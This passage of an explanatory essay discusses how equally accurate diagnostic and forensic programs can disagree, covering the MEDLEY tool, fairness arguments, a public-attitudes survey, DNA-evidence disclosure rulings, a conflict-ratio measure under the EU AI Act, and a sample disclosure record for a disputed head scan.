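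This layout is meant to answer the objection that 30 opinions would overwhelm a doctor. Abtahi accepts that too much information at once can make decisions worse. But contested cases can produce the longest lists of alternative diagnoses. In a case of kidney disease, 53% of the models gave the same main diagnosis, and the system collected 58 alternatives, some implausible.

Hiding the alternatives when consensus is high carries a different risk. The demonstration used 12 invented cases. In the five with the highest consensus (85% to 95%), the leading diagnosis in the published results is not the condition the case is named after. For example, 95% of the models agreed on heart failure in the case called sarcoidosis. Sarcoidosis can cause heart failure, so that answer may be partly right, and some of the other mismatches look like errors in the table. But if the models missed the underlying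 disease, the normal screen would have shown the doctor a strong consensus and hidden any answer that correctly named the disease.

The notes about training data could mislead too. In the case built around familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, European models mentioned the disease 2.0 times each on average, compared with 5.6 times for American models, though one might expect European models to be good at recognising it.

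Abtahi and colleagues describe MEDLEY as "not yet a validated clinical tool" and say their results test feasibility, not diagnostic accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that doctors make better decisions with it. Overload is also much less of a problem for a hospital with two bleed detectors, because one line can hold both results and the share of similar disputes that turned out to be bleeds.

### Is an arbitrary prediction unfair?

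A patient may feel wronged after learning that an equally good program would have given a different answer. Philosophers disagree about whether that feeling is justified.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that arbitrary decisions are morally troubling only in special circumstances, such as when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, and all reject the same person. A single employer with odd hiring criteria does limited harm if the people it rejects can find work elsewhere.

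Suppose half of all equally good hiring models would reject a particular applicant. If ten employers each picked one of these models at random, the chance that all ten would reject the applicant is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten used the same randomly picked model, the chance would be 1 in 2.

Lockfisch and colleagues accept that isolated arbitrary decisions can be harmless, but argue that medicine is different because patients are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent. Patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally good models. A patient in an emergency department also can't collect ten diagnoses the way a job applicant can apply to ten employers.

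The argument from consent is plausible, but it needs a limit. Patients already agree to treatment without hearing what every other doctor would have advised, and Lockfisch and colleagues leave open how far a right to non-arbitrary treatment extends. A reasonable test is whether the disagreement affects a choice the patient has to make. If a radiologist looks at a disputed scan and can plainly see no blood, a note in the medical record is probably enough. If the scan remains unclear and the doctor suggests reversing the patient's blood thinners, they should tell the patient about the disagreement, because it is part of the risk the patient is accepting.

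### What the public thinks

The best evidence on public attitudes comes from an online survey of 358 American adults by Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. The survey first explained that equally good models can make different mistakes and checked that people had understood. It then presented each person with one of eight tasks, including detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax and upgrading airline passengers.

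People answered four seven-point questions about the fairness of an AI system for that task. They then learnt that a second system matched human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and they answered the questions again.

Average ratings hardly changed (p = 0.70). People became slightly less confident that the system's decisions would be good and fair (down 0.12 points) and slightly more inclined to think using it was appropriate (up 0.13).

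The survey may have underestimated the effect. Participants read about the problem in general before their first rating, so that rating may already have been lower for some of them. They also didn't hear that the systems disagreed about them personally. Meyer and colleagues expect that hearing this would make people see the system as less fair.

People had much stronger views about how to settle a disagreement. Each participant made eight choices between two randomly selected methods. They chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when offered one, and a random outcome 27.9% of the time. The preference for a human was stronger in high-stakes tasks. Following the original system was also unpopular, though people usually preferred it to a random outcome.

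The dislike of random outcomes is awkward for philosophers, including Creel and Hellman, who have suggested randomising as a fair response to arbitrariness. Respondents may have disliked random outcomes because the survey could explain little about why a lottery might be fair.

Most people preferred methods that cost nothing extra. But when the task was detecting tumours, giving access to preventive health care or putting an employee on probation, a small extra cost did not significantly affect their choices.

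The survey is good evidence that people would object if an institution ignored a disagreement, and weaker evidence that learning about disagreements in general does little damage to trust. It didn't ask whether people would want to hear about a disagreement in their own case. Meyer and colleagues also suggest that developers tell the public what share of validation cases could get a different answer from an equally good model. That would inform people without requiring a conversation about every disputed scan.

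### Disclosure in criminal cases

The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors in criminal cases have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the defence. If they fail to, the defendant gets relief only if the evidence was material, meaning there is a reasonable probability it would have changed the outcome.

That condition can be hard to meet. Justia's *Washington v. Davila (Majority)* summarises a murder case in which the state failed to disclose that a forensic scientist who analysed some of the DNA evidence had been fired for incompetence. Washington's Supreme Court agreed that the state had suppressed evidence favourable to the defence, but found that the evidence was not material to the outcome of the trial.

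A 2018 decision by the New York trial judge Mark Dwyer, *People v. Seepersad* (reproduced on FindLaw), comes close to answering whether the duty covers a second software run that a laboratory leaves out of its report. The city's laboratory had analysed DNA from a gun with a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool. That analysis assumed three contributors and gave a likelihood ratio of 172 million against the defendant. After Dwyer excluded the result, the laboratory ran an analysis with STRmix, which assumed two contributors and gave a ratio of up to 10 trillion. The defence then asked for the raw data so that its own experts could try other software.

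Dwyer approved the request. The laboratory was acting as an agent of the prosecution, and state law required the prosecution to disclose written reports of scientific tests. Dwyer held that a result stored on a computer counts as a written report even if no one prints it. The constitutional duty also applied, because different programs can give very different results. Prosecutors can't rule out that the raw data would weaken their case until someone has analyzed it with other software.

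By the same reasoning, a laboratory that had run a second program would have to hand over the result, even if it never mentioned the run in its report. But this goes beyond what Dwyer decided, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Dwyer acknowledged that some judges had refused similar requests. New York has since replaced the discovery statute that Dwyer applied.

Two incriminating results can still help the defence if they conflict. The defence in this case could ask why two programs in the same laboratory assumed different numbers of contributors. Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency* describes another defendant who pointed to a large gap between the results of two DNA analyses when asking for TrueAllele's source code.

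### Running several programs and reporting one

Without a duty to disclose every run, a laboratory could try several programs and report only the result that suits the prosecution. Suppose four programs each have a 5% chance of wrongly linking an innocent person to a sample, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A court told only about that program and its validated error rate will think the risk was 5%. If the programs share errors, the chance is lower than 19%, but the court still can't work it out without knowing about the other runs.

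The constitutional duty binds only the prosecution, so unless other rules prevent it, a defence expert could also try four programs and testify about the most helpful one.

An AI developer can similarly choose a favorable grader, because a model's violation rate can depend heavily on the grader, as it did in the test of unhealthy attachment. Cavus (2026) warns in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* that an interested party can also steer individual decisions by choosing among equally accurate models, and that the chosen model may still pass an audit.

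Disclosure should cover every run, including those that nobody intends to rely on. Software can log each run and its settings automatically. The other side also needs enough information to repeat the analysis. The digital rights group EFF (2018) points out that experts who can run forensic software themselves can change the inputs and options and see how the results change.

### Developers, regulators and the EU AI Act

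Developers should hear about disagreements because they may be able to fix the cause. Researchers found the coding error in EuroForMix only because they looked into why its result differed from STRmix's. A hospital can help by sending vendors its disputed scans once it knows the true diagnosis.

Regulators mostly need to know how often disagreements happen and to whom. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that European law already calls for something close to this. They read the EU AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems, usually the developers, to report how well a system performs for specific individuals as well as overall. They suggest doing this by training many models of similar accuracy and counting how often those models disagree about each person:

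conflict ratio = number of models on the less common side / total number of models

δ-ambiguity = share of people whose conflict ratio is above δ

If 40 of 50 models predict that a patient has a disease and 10 predict that the patient doesn't, the conflict ratio is 10/50, or 0.2. A vote of 49 to 1 gives a ratio of 0.02. With the threshold δ set at 0.1, the measure counts only the patient with the 40 to 10 vote. With δ at zero, it counts both patients and is the same as ordinary ambiguity.

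The method seems to need only a few hundred varied models, at least for decision trees, rather than millions, which would be impractical. On data about reoffending, 500 trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million comparable trees.

Variety in the training data mattered more than the number of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial data for which they knew the true conflict ratios. They got estimates close to those ratios from 200 models trained on different random resamples of the data, while 10,000 models all trained on the same data missed much of the conflict.

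Some of the measured conflict may come from less accurate models. In a test on American census data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and any model within ten percentage points of it counted as comparable, so a model that was right only 68% of the time would be included.

The legal argument is also open to dispute. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires information on a system's performance, "when appropriate", regarding "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote it. Under the full wording, a provider could argue that separate accuracy figures for groups such as older and younger patients are enough.

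They also recommend that deployers, such as hospitals, use conflict ratios to decide which cases need human oversight, but acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The paper gives earlier start dates of August 2026 and August 2027, which the European Union has since postponed.

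Products already on sale may be exempt for longer. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without new obligations until the design changes significantly.

Even if regulators adopt this reading of the Act, each provider would compare only variants of its own model. Neither provider's documents would show how often its product disagrees with the other's, so a hospital that runs both would have to count the disagreements itself.

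### What disclosure can cost

Disclosure may reduce trust. Meyer and colleagues found little sign of this in their survey, but they cite earlier research in which people trusted a model less after seeing it give conflicting answers. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since anyone who thought a program was nearly always right should be less sure after learning that a competing product often contradicts it.

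Disclosing the disagreement may also lead doctors to order tests mainly to protect themselves. In the earlier illustration with two 90% systems, following up every disputed result would mean testing 1,710 healthy people to find 90 who were ill. That might be acceptable if the follow-up is a quick second reading, but not if it is a risky procedure. Telling doctors that only 5% of people with such disputed results have the disease gives them a reason not to order the procedure automatically.

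Abtahi and colleagues say that clinicians often feel they remain liable even when an opaque AI system has influenced the decision. A written record of a disagreement could help an injured patient argue that the hospital ignored a warning. The same record could protect a doctor who investigated the disagreement and wrote down the reasons for the decision.

Most worryingly, an institution can avoid a disclosure rule by never running a second system. A rule that applies only to institutions with two systems penalises the more careful hospital or laboratory, while patients and defendants elsewhere face the same errors without anybody noticing.

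Dwyer's decision offers a partial solution for DNA evidence. If the laboratory has to hand over its raw data, the defence can run a second program even when the laboratory hasn't. A hospital could also keep the original scans so that a patient or an investigator can have another program analyse them later. Regulators could require every vendor to compare its product with competitors on a shared set of past cases, which would reveal disagreements between systems even if users ran only one.

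### What a useful disclosure contains

A disclosure should identify the systems, their inputs and thresholds, how far apart the results were, and how somebody settled the matter. Here is an invented example for a disputed head scan:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | Program A, version 3.1, and program B, version 2.4 |
| Inputs | Both analysed the same thin slices from the 02:10 scan |
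| Thresholds | A flags the top 10% of scans and B flags the top 8% |
| Results | A placed this scan in the top 4% and B in the top 30%, so only A flagged it |
| Past disputes | When only A flagged a scan, 24 of 160 showed a bleed |
| Other runs | None |
| How it was settled | The radiologist on duty read the scan at 02:25, judged the marked area to be calcium and ordered a repeat scan in six hours |

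The results appear as rankings because raw scores from two products may not be comparable. Here the rankings show that a small change in either threshold would not have removed the disagreement. According to the record of past disputes, a flag from A alone is right about 15% of the time, so the radiologist still wanted a repeat scan.

The treating doctor mainly needs the results, the record of past disputes and the radiologist's reading. A vendor needs the scan, the settings and eventually the true diagnosis, with the patient's identity removed. If the case goes to court, both sides should get the whole record and the original scan. The patient can simply be told that one of two programs flagged a possible bleed, that a radiologist thinks it is only calcium, and that the patient will have another scan in six hours to check.
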